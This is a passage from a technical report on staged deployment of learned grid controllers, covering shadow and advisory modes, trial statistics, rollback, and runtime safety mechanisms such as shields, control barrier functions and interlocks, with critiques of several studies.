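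The simplest measure of success is how much load the controller disconnects, but it can mislead by itself. Suppose a controller sheds 20% less load than the fixed rules in 99 faults but lets the voltage collapse in the hundredth. It would have a better average, yet it could cause a far larger outage. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency LoadShedding of Power Systems* (2020) is an early attempt to make safety part of the learning problem. Whatever the training method, a test should count every fault in which the voltage doesn't recover as a failure, however much load the controller saved in other faults.

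## By what stages does a controller move from the twin to the live grid?

A controller that has passed its simulated tests has never read a real meter, operated a real switch or dealt with a real fault. A utility can introduce these one at a time. If something goes wrong, the engineers have a better idea of the cause, and the damage stays small.

### Six stages of authority

Engineers first train and test the controller on the offline twin, using stored grid states. They then connect the twin to live measurements, so the controller practises on the grid's current state, including maintenance outages and missing readings. In shadow mode, the controller receives live data but only logs its decisions, while operators or existing automation run the grid. In advisory mode, it recommends actions to an operator, who decides. It then gets closed-loop control of a small area within narrow limits,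 and finally wider authority.

The live-fed twin and shadow mode test different things, though they look alike. Engineers can simulate a fault in the live-fed twin every few minutes, and the twin carries out the controller's commands. In shadow mode, engineers have to wait for a real fault, and the controller has to handle the data that come with it, perhaps from a sensor that lost power along with the feeder.

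| Stage | What the controller may do | New evidence | Needed to advance | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline twin | Change the simulation only | Behaviour in thousands of faults, including rare ones | A pass on unseen cases, and results at least as good as the existing method's | An unsafe action, which means retraining |
| Live-fed twin | Change a simulation of today's grid | Response to real loads, switch positions and bad readings | Safe actions, and a twin that matches the meters for weeks | A twin that drifts from the meters |
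| Shadow mode | Write decisions to a log | Decisions in real faults, and how long they take | No unsafe decision, and an explanation for each disagreement with operators | An unsafe or late decision |
| Advisory mode | Recommend actions | Measured effects of the actions operators accept | Effects that match the twin's predictions | Unexpected effects, or advice that operators often have to correct |
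| Closed loop, small area | Send commands within narrow limits | Whether commands arrive, switches move and control returns cleanly | A set number of clean operations | An unsafe command or a failed return to manual control |
| Wider authority | Control more feeders, or work within looser limits | Behaviour in new places and conditions | The same gate again at each extension | Any of the above, or a change to the software or network |

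How far back the controller goes should depend on what failed. If a radio message arrives late but the decision was right, the controller only needs to go back to advisory mode while engineers repair the link. If the loading after a switching operation doesn't match the twin's prediction, the utility has to return the controller to the live-fed twin, because the same error may have affected its training.

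Commercial FLISR software already has settings for several of these stages. Oracle's *Setting the System FLISR Mode* lists disabled, manual and automatic modes. In manual mode, according to Oracle's *Generating a Switch Plan with FLISR in Manual Mode*, the operator inspects the proposed solutions, adjusts them if necessary and reviews the resulting plan. The operator can then work through the steps one by one or let the software carry them all out. In automatic mode, according to Oracle's *Executing FLISR in Automatic Mode*, the software chooses a plan by fixed rules and carries it out without waiting for the operator. A "restore only" mode lets a feeder help resupply its neighbours, but the software will not restore supply after a fault on the feeder itself. A utility could use settings like these to give a learned controller different authority on different feeders.

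Some people would stop at advisory mode. An opinion article in the trade magazine POWER recommends starting with a twin that has no connection to the grid, and leaving the final decision to a human even as the software improves. Waiting for an operator does little harm when voltage settings change once an hour. It can do much more in feeder restoration, where the delay can push an outage past the five-minute mark. The case for going beyond advisory mode therefore depends on how much a delay of a few minutes matters for the task.

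### What shadow mode can't measure

The weakness of shadow mode is that nobody carries out the recommended action, so its effect still has to come from a simulation.

Suppose a fault cuts off two healthy sections of a feeder, and either of two neighbouring feeders, North and South, could resupply them. The controller recommends South, but the operator uses North. The meters show only the result of using North, so engineers have to go back to the twin to score the controller's recommendation. If the twin has homes on South assigned to the wrong phase, the score will be wrong in the same way as in the offline tests.

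When the controller's action matches the operator's, the meters show its effect. But these will often be the easy cases, and a controller that always matches the operator offers only speed. When their actions differ, the controller's might be better or worse, but there is no measurement of its effect.

Engineers can improve the estimate by starting from what actually happened:

$$\hat y_c = y_o + (m_c - m_o).$$

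Here $y_o$ is the measured result of the operator's action, and $m_o$ and $m_c$ are the twin's predictions for the operator's action and the controller's. Suppose the twin predicts a lowest voltage of 0.965 per unit for the operator's action and 0.955 for the controller's. Based on the twin alone, the controller's action is acceptable because the voltage stays above 0.95. But the meters recorded 0.958 after the operator's action, so the corrected estimate for the controller is 0.948, which is too low. The correction removes only errors that affect both predictions equally, so it would not reveal a wrong impedance on South.

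Shadow mode is even less informative about a series of decisions. The Croatian transmission operator HOPS has an automatic voltage controller that uses conventional optimisation, not learning. *Application of fully automated centralized voltage regulation in transmission system operation management* (Rubeša, Rekić and colleagues, 2023) reports a field test of this controller. Its first run moved the taps of 17 transformers and two adjustable reactors by a total of 39 steps. The next eight runs, about an hour apart, each needed between 0 and 16 steps. The first move was large because each piece of equipment had previously followed its own local regulator.

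In shadow mode, the taps would have stayed where the local regulators put them. The optimiser would probably have recommended a large move every hour, so the log would have greatly exaggerated the wear on the equipment. The log would also have contained no evidence of how the optimiser behaves after its own first move. Shadow mode has the same problem with a learned controller that makes several decisions in a row, because each decision starts from a grid state that the controller's earlier decisions did not affect.

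Some quantities can be learned only by acting on the grid. Lowering the voltage on a feeder usually reduces demand, but the size of the effect depends on what customers have plugged in. *Volt-VAR* (Weikert, 2024), a guide for US electric cooperatives, says demand falls by 0.3% to 1%, or sometimes more, for each 1% cut in voltage. Engineers find the figure for a particular feeder by changing the voltage in steps at peak load and measuring the power.

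Weikert describes four levels of voltage control, from equipment that regulates itself locally to continuous control of all the equipment through SCADA. At one intermediate level, an operator changes the voltage settings remotely. This requires little investment and lets a cooperative measure the effect before paying for the meter data and software that closed-loop control requires. A learned controller in advisory mode would provide the same kind of evidence, because operators would carry out some of its recommendations and meters would record the results.

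### How little a live trial can prove

Take a utility that runs a restoration controller in shadow mode on 50 feeders, each with two faults a year. In six months it can expect

$$50\times 2\times 0.5=50\text{ faults}.$$

If the controller makes the right decision in all 50 faults, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on its error rate of about 6%, or one wrong decision in every 17 faults. To lower that bound to 0.1%, the utility would need about 3,000 consecutive correct decisions, which would take 30 years on these feeders.

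Even 50 may be an overcount. If a single storm causes 20 of the faults, and results within the storm have a correlation of 0.5, those 20 provide about as much evidence as two independent faults. The bound then rises to roughly 9%.

Shadow mode is harmless, so a utility can collect faults faster by running it on every feeder that has the sensors, including feeders where it won't give the controller authority for years. CenterPoint's smart-grid project upgraded about 180 of the utility's 1,500 feeders. At two faults a year each, those 180 would provide 360 faults in a year and a bound of about 0.8%. The U.S. Department of Energy counted 266 FLISR operations, which would have given a bound of 1.1% even if all of them had gone exactly right.

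This provides little evidence about the rare faults for which a learned controller might be most useful. If simultaneous faults on two feeders that share a neighbour occur once a year on average across the 50 feeders, there is a 61% chance that six months will pass without one. Evidence on such cases therefore has to come mostly from the twin.

The live trial is still important for testing the twin. Each real fault provides only one decision to score, but it may produce hundreds of voltage and current readings, and engineers can compare all of them with the twin's predictions for the same switching. If the predictions are accurate for ordinary faults, engineers have more reason to trust the twin's results for rare ones. They still shouldn't trust those results completely, because a double fault may load the feeders far more heavily than any fault in the comparison.

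### How conventional automation made the move

NSTAR, the utility that served Boston, moved its FLISR system from operator control to automatic switching in steps that closely match those above. At first, operators worked out and controlled each restoration themselves. Next, the software worked out the switching sequence by simulation, but an operator had to validate it before any command went out. Finally, the software acted alone. According to the Department of Energy, NSTAR tested all 166 of its automatic restoration loops with operator validation and moved them to full automation in 2013.

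CenterPoint planned to move to full automation area by area. Before giving up operator validation, it wanted more experience to be sure that the field devices and central software worked together accurately and reliably. It then intended to try full automation on a limited number of substations and feeders before using it widely.

It makes sense to run a learned controller in advisory mode on every feeder, to collect as many decisions as possible, but to let it switch automatically on only a few. NSTAR could move all its loops in one year partly because engineers can usually read the rules of conventional software and work out what it will do, which they can't do with a neural network.

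The choice of pilot feeders also matters. The Southern Company utilities needed 20 feeder templates for their FLISR systems, although vendors had first offered two or three. If a controller's five pilot feeders all fit the same template, good results on them are weak evidence that it will work on the other 19 types.

Field equipment produced problems that a simulation could easily have left out. NSTAR found that its radio network did not cover some of the sites where it was installing switches, and battery failures were among the most common maintenance problems across the projects. Georgia Power did without field trials. It instead built a simulator independent of its SCADA and FLISR software, and used it to test the vendors' products on many scenarios and to train operators. That may be reasonable for software with fixed rules, but a learned controller would still need field trials because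 its errors are harder to anticipate when writing the scenarios.

Utilities have no standard acceptance test for moving a learned controller from the twin to the live grid. In T&D World's *Real-Time Grid Automation Vs. Power Interruptions*, an engineer says that even conventional FLISR systems have no standardised performance test, and that EPRI is developing a framework for testing them before full-scale use.

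Voltage control on transmission grids has gone through similar steps. PJM, which operates the grid in 13 US states and the District of Columbia, planned three phases for an automatic voltage controller: an offline evaluation, an online evaluation on a real-time test system, and production. *New Approach to Voltage/Reactive Power Management for PJM System* (Tong, 2010) presents offline results for 24 hourly snapshots of one day in June. The controller cut simulated voltage violations by about 21% over the whole day, but increased them in four consecutive snapshots between 9:00 and noon, in the worst case from 746 to 975. A gate would have had to check each hour, not just the daily total, to hold the controller back until somebody explained the increase.

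PJM also ran the controller in parallel with its existing system for nine months from January 2010. *Voltage control practices and tools used for system voltage control of PJM* (Tong, Souder and colleagues, 2011) puts the average reduction in transmission losses at 1.19%, worth more than $17 million a year. The paper describes these benefits as potential, which is accurate because the savings were calculated while the controller ran alongside the existing system.

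HOPS built its voltage controller to run in a closed loop every 15, 30 or 60 minutes, but at first mostly used a semi-automatic mode in which a dispatcher sends the commands. Rubeša and colleagues say an operator should be aware of the risks even with safety algorithms in place. HOPS also gave the controller narrower voltage limits than European rules require. On the 220-kilovolt network, it must keep the voltage between 210 and 244 kilovolts, while the rules allow 198 to 246. Dispatchers can exclude any of eight zones.

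The most useful idea in the HOPS design is to make the controller's authority depend on the size of the action. If the controller calculates an unusually large change, such as more than three tap steps on a transformer, the software doesn't send it until a dispatcher confirms. The controller can therefore run in a closed loop for small changes and in advisory mode for large ones. A utility could apply the same rule to a learned controller and raise the threshold as evidence accumulates.

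Rubeša and colleagues compare four days of closed-loop optimisation with four days of local regulation. Voltages stayed within the limits only during the optimised days, but the weather and load may also have differed between the two periods. A utility could get stronger evidence by choosing at random each morning whether to run the new controller or the old one that day.

New generators go through hold points, where work stops until the equipment passes a test. Under European connection rules, a large new power station first gets permission to energise its own equipment, then to generate for a limited period, and finally to operate permanently. The Danish transmission operator Energinet's guide to the final permission, *Vejledning til FON final operational notification endelig driftstilladelse*, includes tests of how the plant responds to high and low frequency. It also includes a step test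 of the voltage regulator while the machine runs without load, when a bad response can do least harm.

A learned policy needs many more tests at each hold point than a generator does, because it can handle one fault correctly and mishandle a slightly different one. A generator's voltage regulator that responds well to one small step will respond much the same way to the next.

### Plans from data-centre cooling

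Researchers have also published plans for deploying learned controllers in data-centre cooling, where a bad decision can overheat the servers. Parts of these plans are only proposals.

*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores several trained controllers in a "policy reservoir". Candidate controllers run first in a twin of the cooling system, which is kept up to date with live measurements, and experts check them. In case studies on a real data centre's cooling system, the paper reports energy savings of up to 4.09% over conventional control, with no breach of the data centre's service commitments. But it describes learned control in production-scale data centres as at an early stage.

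*LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen et al., 2025) provides a test environment based on a digital twin of the cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It also proposes a set of language-model agents that would run the cooling and explain each action to operators. The researchers train a decision tree to imitate the learned policy, which could help at a promotion gate because an engineer can read the tree branch by branch. The tree only approximates the policy, so a utility that plans to install the policy cannot rely on a review of the tree alone. If it installs the tree instead, the tree needs its own tests.

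### An invented promotion plan

The plan below is for a feeder-restoration controller on 50 feeders that together have 100 faults a year. All its numbers are invented for illustration. An unsafe action here means closing a switch onto a fault, overloading a neighbouring feeder or pushing voltage outside the 5% band.

| Stage | Minimum trial | Gate | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline twin | 30,000 unseen faults, plus 3,000 storm cases with several faults each | No unsafe action; no more customer minutes lost than with existing FLISR | An unsafe action: retrain, then use new cases |
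| Live-fed twin | 3 months, with 10 simulated faults an hour | No unsafe action; simulated voltage within 1% of the meters for 95% of readings | Less than 95% for a week: correct the twin and restart |
| Shadow mode | 12 months and 80 real faults | No unsafe decision; a plan within 30 seconds in 95% of faults | An unsafe decision: offline twin |
| Advisory mode | 12 months and 80 real faults | No unsafe recommendation; loading within 5 percentage points of the prediction in 95% of operations | Two errors above 10 points: live-fed twin |
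| Closed loop on 5 feeders | 12 months and 60 planned drills | No unsafe command; every drill finishes or stops safely | An unsafe command: shadow mode on all feeders |
| Closed loop on 15 feeders, then 50 | 6 months at each size | The five-feeder gate again | The same triggers |

During the five-feeder trial, the controller may act alone only if there is a single fault, the plan needs no more than four switching operations, and the neighbouring feeder will stay below 80% of its limit. It stays in advisory mode in all other cases, and always during a storm or where a crew is working on the line. These limits stay the same when the trial grows to 15 feeders, because loosening them at the same time would make it hard for the utility to tell which change had caused a problem.

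The 30,000 clean offline tests put an upper bound of about 0.01% on the unsafe-action rate, if the test cases reflect real conditions and the twin is accurate. The 160 real faults in shadow and advisory mode give a weaker bound of 1.9%. The five feeders will have about ten faults in their year, which alone would give a bound of 26%.

The five-feeder stage and the drills check that commands reach the switches, that the switches move, and that operators can take control back. In each drill, the controller moves a healthy section to a neighbouring feeder and back at a quiet hour, so the utility doesn't have to wait for faults. The stage's ten faults don't prove that the controller makes good decisions.

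Requiring zero unsafe decisions at each gate is a weaker test than it sounds. A controller that makes unsafe decisions in 2% of faults has a 20% chance of getting through 80 faults without one. If the developer adjusts it without improving it and tries twice more, the chance that it passes at least once in the three attempts is nearly half. The utility should therefore record failed attempts and demand a longer trial after each. A fairly good controller, with an unsafe rate of 0.5%, will also fail the same gate about one time in three.

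The plan takes at least 51 months from the live-fed twin to the end of the 50-feeder trial, and longer if too few faults occur. A utility could shorten it by including more feeders in shadow mode. Requiring fewer faults would be a poor way to save time, because the bounds are already loose.

### Retraining, network changes and rollback

Over 51 months, the developer will want to retrain the controller, solar farms will connect to the distribution network, and vendors will update their software. So the utility needs to know exactly which version of the controller each piece of evidence came from.

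Version control means keeping an exact record of every version and of who changed what. For a learned controller, the record should include the neural network, training data, reward, random seed and code, the version of the twin, the limits on the controller's actions, and the software that prepares its inputs. If an update to that software changes power readings from kilowatts to megawatts, the same network will receive numbers a thousand times smaller and may make very different decisions. A good check is to replay a logged decision from its recorded inputs, since a different result means something is missing from the record.

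The East China tests showed that a retrained policy is a new controller, even if only the random seed has changed. It therefore has to start again on the offline twin. It can then run in shadow mode while the approved version stays in service, so that both receive the same live faults.

Some of the evidence from an earlier version of the controller can carry over to a new one. Suppose the utility has recorded 160 faults, and the new version makes the same decision as the old one in 150 of them. Where the old decision was carried out, its measured effect is still valid evidence, and engineers can concentrate on the other ten faults. But the agreement is weak evidence if the developer retrained the controller on those 160 faults, so the utility should keep some of them out of the training data.

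An unchanged controller still needs retesting when the network changes. A new tie switch gives it an option it has never had, and a new solar farm can reverse the flow on a feeder. After such a change, the operator should update the twin, return the affected feeder and its neighbours to advisory mode, and rerun their test cases. The rest of the area can continue as before, unless the controller plans for all the feeders together.

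The Department of Energy found that the automated field devices used in conventional FLISR needed more frequent software updates than traditional equipment, and often more field tests as a result. Pepco Holdings, which supplies Washington and parts of nearby states, was moving to wireless updates to install new versions faster. But faster updates can also let a faulty version reach every switch before anyone notices. A utility can avoid that by updating a few devices first and waiting until they have operated correctly before updating the rest.

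Rollback means returning to the last approved version when a new one fails. Changing the software is quick if the utility has kept that version ready to run, but it does not move any switches back. If customers were moved to a neighbouring feeder to restore their power, the old version has to start from that arrangement. The old version may also be untested on the present network, for example if the utility has built a new tie switch since that version was last in service.

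Rollback takes another step for voltage control because HOPS has to switch off the local regulators before its central controller can take over. To end central control safely, HOPS must make sure each regulator is back on with a suitable setting. A utility should therefore rehearse rollback before each promotion, from an awkward switching arrangement as well as the normal one, and time how long the older controls take to resume running the feeder.

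## What stops a harmful command once the controller is connected?

Rollback removes a bad version of the controller after someone notices a problem. One command can overload a line long before that, so a connected controller also needs safeguards that act on every decision. Some check the measurements before the policy receives them. Others check the command, and the final checks are in the substation, beyond the reach of control-room software.

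### Checking the inputs

Simple tests catch many bad readings, such as a voltage of zero on a line carrying power, or a time stamp ten minutes old. The software can also compare each reading with the state estimator's value. If an important reading fails a test, the controller should stop acting on that part of the grid. Reusing the last good value would keep the controller running, but on information that gets older with every decision.

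Deliberate attacks are harder to catch, because an attacker who knows the network can falsify several readings so that they agree with one another. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, study attacks that pass the conventional checks and are further distorted to hide them from a neural-network detector. Their defence uses a pool of detectors instead of a single fixed one, which makes the distortion harder to design. In simulations, its accuracy was up to 94.2% alone and more than 99% when combined with a defence based on the grid's physics. Even 99% may be too low for routine use, because a check every five minutes would raise about three false alarms a day if all the errors were false alarms.

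Correct readings can also describe a situation unlike anything in training. Testing each reading against its usual range misses unusual combinations, so a standard measure of unfamiliarity considers them together:

$$d^2=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

Here $x$ is the set of readings, $\mu$ their averages in the training data, and $\Sigma$ a matrix of how much the readings vary and how closely they move together. Suppose the loads of two neighbouring towns have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, $d^2$ is about 4. If one is two above and the other two below, $d^2$ is 80, although each load is still only two standard deviations from its average. When $d^2$ exceeds some threshold, the controller should hand over to its fallback.

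Robotics experiments in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) suggest why this check matters and how much it can interfere with a controller. A safety filter built on a learned model raised one robot controller's failure rate from 44% to 51% but cut another's from 41% to 30%. For the second controller, a version that also avoided situations where its model was uncertain cut failures to 20%. However, this version overrode about 38% of the actions, compared with 7% for the ordinary filter. There would be little reason to install a grid controller that gave way to its fallback that often.

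### Narrowing the choice of action

The next safeguard is a fixed list of allowed actions. The policy can't choose an action outside the list, however highly it scores that action. The software enforces this with a mask, which removes unavailable options before the policy chooses. The mask in *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) leaves only "do nothing" for equipment that is under maintenance or has switched too recently to switch again.

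How well the list blocks harmful commands depends on how the designer draws it up. The survival ranking that Marchesini and colleagues used measures performance and doesn't rule out dangerous choices. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) instead uses a structural rule that every busbar must have either no lines or at least two. Losing one line then can't cut off the generators and customers on a busbar, but it can still overload a remaining line because the rule covers only connections.

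A list of stored actions can also be too strict during an outage, when the controller most needs options. According to *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025), many stored actions in Grid2Op set the busbar of every connection at a substation, including lines that are out of service. The simulator rejected these actions, so a single outage disabled all the switching options at both ends of the lost line. When the researchers corrected this, the average score of an existing learned agent rose from 37.1 to 39.4 on the RTE competition scale, with no change to its policy.

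The next safeguard is to limit the size and frequency of commands. HOPS, for example, requires a dispatcher's approval for a change of more than three tap steps. A cap on each command isn't enough, because a controller that may shift 20 megawatts every five minutes can shift 240 in an hour. The controller also needs a limit on the total over an hour or a day, and a minimum time between operations of the same switch. However, these limits don't account for a command's effect on the grid, so they can still allow a small action, such as opening one switch, that overloads half a region.

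### The safety shield

A safety shield predicts the effect of a command before letting it through. Let $\hat\rho_\ell(s,a)$ be the predicted loading of line $\ell$ if the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\mathcal{A}(s)$ be the actions that remain after the earlier checks. The safe ones are

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)=\left\{a\in\mathcal{A}(s):\ \max_{\ell}\hat\rho_\ell(s,a)\le\rho_{\max}\right\},$$

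where $\rho_{\max}$ is the set limit, usually 1 or a little less. The shield then sends

$$S(s,a)=\begin{cases}a & \text{if } a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s),\\[4pt] \arg\min_{a'\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} D(a,a') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The distance $D$ measures how much two actions differ, for instance by counting the switches that only one of them operates. The shield leaves a safe proposal unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe action.

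If three equal lines, each rated at 100 megawatts, share 240 megawatts, each carries 80 megawatts, a loading of 0.8. Suppose the controller then proposes opening one line. That would raise the other two to 120 megawatts each, a loading of 1.2, so the shield blocks the command and substitutes a do-nothing action, which keeps every line at 0.8.

Now suppose one of the lines trips by itself. The other two then carry 120 megawatts each, the same overload that the shield would have prevented, and doing nothing leaves it in place. Together, the two lines can carry only 200 megawatts, so the controller has to reduce the flow by 40 megawatts, by redispatch or by disconnecting customers. Even that reduction leaves both lines at their limit.

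The example also shows that the definition doesn't cover states where no available action is safe. If the size limit allows only 20 megawatts per step, the best available action lowers the loading from 1.2 to 1.1, which is still above the loading limit. $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is then empty, and the formula has no solution. A shield that always falls back on doing nothing would block the 20-megawatt reduction and leave the larger overload. A better rule is to choose the action with the lowest predicted overload and alert the operator.

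The shield can also approve a command that leaves the grid unable to withstand the next failure. Before the trip, it allowed 240 megawatts on three lines, although losing any one would overload the other two. To enforce N-1 security, the shield also has to predict the loading after each possible loss, which means thousands of calculations per proposal on a large grid. Dogoulis and Cordy describe this as a trade-off in which simulating more candidates improves safety but takes more computing time. Their neural network predicts loadings quickly, but a shield that relied on it alone would repeat its errors. If a prediction arrives too late, or the power-flow calculation fails to find a solution, the shield should refuse the proposal.

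### Testing the shield after forced outages

Gitesh Malik tested a shield of this kind in the April 2026 preprint *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*. He forced a line outage on a 14-bus grid in Grid2Op and ran each controller for up to 200 steps. The table gives averages over 20 episodes.

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Proposals blocked |
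|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Learned policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

Adding the shield tripled survival, but the average peak loading stayed well above 1. This contradicts the preprint's description of safety as a "runtime invariant", a condition that always holds. The outages may have caused some of the overloads directly, as in the three-line example. But the hierarchical policy, which chooses among broader switching goals, averaged a peak of only 0.85 in the same type of test, so an outage alone probably didn't overload the grid in most episodes.

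A more likely explanation is that the shield checks only one step ahead. Suppose the three lines carry a total of 90 megawatts at night. Opening one leaves 45 on each of the others, and opening a second leaves 90 on the last, which has a limit of 100. Both actions pass the check. When the load returns to 240 megawatts in the morning, the last line is at 2.4 times its limit. According to the preprint's appendix, the controller could only do nothing or disconnect a line, so it could not reconnect the ones it had opened.

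The best result is weak evidence about the shield's effect, because the shield blocked about one proposal in every four episodes. For this test, Malik didn't report results for the hierarchical policy without a shield or for a controller that does nothing. The hierarchical policy may have survived mainly by leaving the grid alone.

On the larger grid, the learned policy without a shield and the hierarchical policy with one both survived all 200 steps, with average peak loadings of 0.88 and 0.87 respectively. That test was too easy to show whether the shield prevents blackouts.

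Other weaknesses make the preprint a poor basis for a decision. It has one author, and its main tests use only 20 or 30 short episodes. The main text describes redispatch and a search for the nearest safe action, but the appendix describes neither and says only that any proposed action with a loading above 0.98 becomes "do nothing". The large grid has 59 lines in one passage and 118 buses in another, but connecting 118 buses takes at least 117 lines. The text is also unfinished and still contains an instruction to insert the charts.

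*Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* tests simulation checks more thoroughly, using 52 one-week scenarios and 20 random seeds. Its controller learned by imitating good simulated actions rather than by reinforcement learning. When a line reaches 90% of its limit, the software simulates the controller's suggestions in order and carries out the first that brings every line back below 90%. If none does, it takes no action. The median run lasted 1,293 of 2,016 steps, or about four and a half days, so these checks did not prevent blackouts on a difficult grid.

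The researchers then added an N-1 check. For each of the ten best suggested actions, the software also simulated the loss of each line, except one whose loss always led to a cascade, and chose the action with the lowest worst-case loading. The average score rose from 43.84 to 44.43. The researchers count this as an improvement, but it could easily be chance, since the scores had a standard deviation of more than 3 points across seeds and the median fell slightly. When every action failed the N-1 check, the software went back to the ordinary check, so the extra protection was missing when the grid was weakest.

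### Projection, barriers and switching

A shield suits switching, where the options are separate. Other methods suit continuous settings or replace the whole controller instead of a single command.

| Method | What it does with an unsafe proposal | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety shield | Substitutes the nearest safe action on the list | A prediction for each candidate |
| Projection | Moves the proposed setting to the nearest one that meets all the constraints | Constraints in mathematical form |
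| Control barrier function | Changes the setting just enough to slow the approach to a limit | A model of how the grid moves over time |
| Switching to a verified controller | Hands control to the fallback | A fallback with a proven safe region |

Suppose the controller in the example proposes a reduction of 25 megawatts after the line trip. Projection changes it to 40, the smallest reduction that meets the limit. But the safe action nearest to the proposal isn't always the best one. When the controller chooses among separate options, an alternative described in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) is to pick the safe action that the learned controller scores highest.

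A policy may not learn the limits if projection corrects its mistakes throughout training. *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2025) calls this projection dependence and tries to avoid it by relying on projection at first, then gradually relying more on the policy itself. Even with a policy trained this way, a utility should keep projection in service and treat frequent corrections as a sign that the policy needs retraining.

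A control barrier function $h(x)$ is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. In the simplest case, the controller may use only settings for which

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how quickly the grid may approach the limit. If the lower voltage limit is 0.95 per unit, $h$ can be the voltage minus 0.95. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 per second, the voltage may fall by at most 0.01 per second when it is at 0.97, and by half that at 0.96. The nearer it is to the limit, the more slowly it may fall.

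On a real grid, a command passes through several layers of equipment before it changes the voltage, so the condition has to cover more than the first rate of change. Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, developed a filter that handles this and tested it in dynamic simulations of standard grids. On a 39-bus grid with a 15% rise in load, the filter reduced the worst voltage violation by a factor of about 5.6 on the method's own scale. If that violation was a low voltage, the voltage fell to roughly 0.92 per unit instead of 0.84. With a 20% rise, the grid collapsed after 2.61 seconds without the filter and survived the full 3.8-second simulation with it, although the voltage still left the permitted band.

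In both cases the generators' voltage controls lacked the range to hold the limit. When no setting can meet every condition, the filter allows a violation and the mathematical guarantee no longer applies. Albustami and colleagues did certify two milder cases, with a 2% rise in load and a small allowance for forecast error. The filter had 20 milliseconds to calculate each command. In the collapse case it averaged 15.4 milliseconds but once took 86.9, so it would need a rule for what to send when the calculation is late.

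A safety filter that prevents one problem may also interfere with another service. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) notes that little research has examined whether these filters would limit the ability of batteries or solar plants to support grid frequency. For example, a filter could reduce a battery's output to protect local voltage just when the wider grid needs the power.

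One safeguard switches to a verified controller instead of repairing each harmful command. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, applied this approach to a solar inverter on a small local grid, simulated in real time. The fallback was a droop controller, which adjusts its output in proportion to the deviation from target. They proved that it could keep the voltage within 3% of its target from a certain set of starting conditions. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the software predicts whether the learned controller's next command could take the system out of that set, allowing for prediction error. If it could, the software switches to the droop controller.

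The switch to the fallback controller was tested with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the switch happened on average 2.8 steps, or about 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have exceeded the limit, which is late enough to leave the learned controller in charge most of the time. The trained controller never triggered the switch in the performance tests, and it settled the voltage in 68 to 81 milliseconds, compared with 102 to 116 for the fallback. The proof covers a mathematical model of a few devices, and extending it to a grid with thousands of buses would be much harder.

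### When the shield repeats the policy's error

A shield is useful only if it can catch the policy's mistakes. If the policy was trained on a twin with a wrong line impedance, and the shield uses the same twin for its predictions, that one mistake defeats both safeguards through what is called a common-cause error.

Suppose the three lines carry a total of 180 megawatts. In the twin they are identical, so opening one leaves 90 megawatts on each of the others, and the shield accepts the command. But if one of the remaining lines actually has 1.5 times the impedance of the other, they carry 72 and 108 megawatts, and the line carrying 108 is overloaded. The policy learned that opening the line was safe, and the shield accepts the command, because both rely on the same wrong impedance value from the twin.

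Let $p$ be the chance that the policy proposes a harmful command, $c$ the share of those proposals that come from an error the shield also has, and $q$ the chance that the shield misses any other harmful proposal. The chance that a harmful command gets through is then

$$p\left[c+(1-c)q\right].$$

If $p$ and $q$ are both 1% and the controller and safeguard share no errors, a harmful command gets through in one decision in 10,000. If half the harmful proposals come from shared errors, one gets through in about one decision in 200. In that case, a utility that multiplied the two failure rates would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 50.

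Experiments outside the power sector show how much a filter depends on its model. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026), a filter for robot controllers with an exact simulator raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points in all eight combinations of controller and benchmark, but it also made up to seven safe episodes unsafe in each combination. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) gives an example in which the model was wrong. It predicted that a safety score would drop to about 0.5, while the real value stayed near 1. The shield would have stepped in needlessly, and an error in the other direction would have made it miss a real failure.

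The shield needs some evidence that didn't come from the training twin. It could use a model that another team built from separate records, or a simple rule based on line meters. In the example, the meters would have shown unequal flows on three supposedly identical lines before anybody opened one. The software can also compare the measured flows with its prediction after each action, and reverse the action if they differ too much. Expert checks, like those in Zhang and colleagues' data-centre cooling system, add some independence if the experts look at more than the twin's own results.

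A lower limit on predicted loading leaves a margin for the twin's errors. The twin predicted a loading of 0.9, but the real loading was 1.08, which is 1.2 times as high. A limit of 0.83 (1/1.2) would have blocked the action. Engineers can base the margin on how far the twin's past predictions differed from measurements. A wide margin also blocks useful actions, and no reasonable margin compensates for a switch that the twin shows in the wrong position.

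### Interlocks and protection relays

Commands that pass the shield must then pass the equipment's own interlocks. An isolating switch, for example, can't safely interrupt a heavy current, so an interlock keeps it from opening while the circuit breaker in series with it is closed. Another prevents anyone from earthing a live line. Before a breaker joins two separately energised parts of the grid, a synchronism check confirms that their voltages are closely enough aligned. These devices use local signals, so a wrong impedance in the twin doesn't affect them.

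But interlocks only protect against dangerous switching at one place and don't prevent problems elsewhere on the grid. In the three-line example, an interlock would allow the controller to open the breaker because the breaker can open safely, even though this would overload the other two lines.

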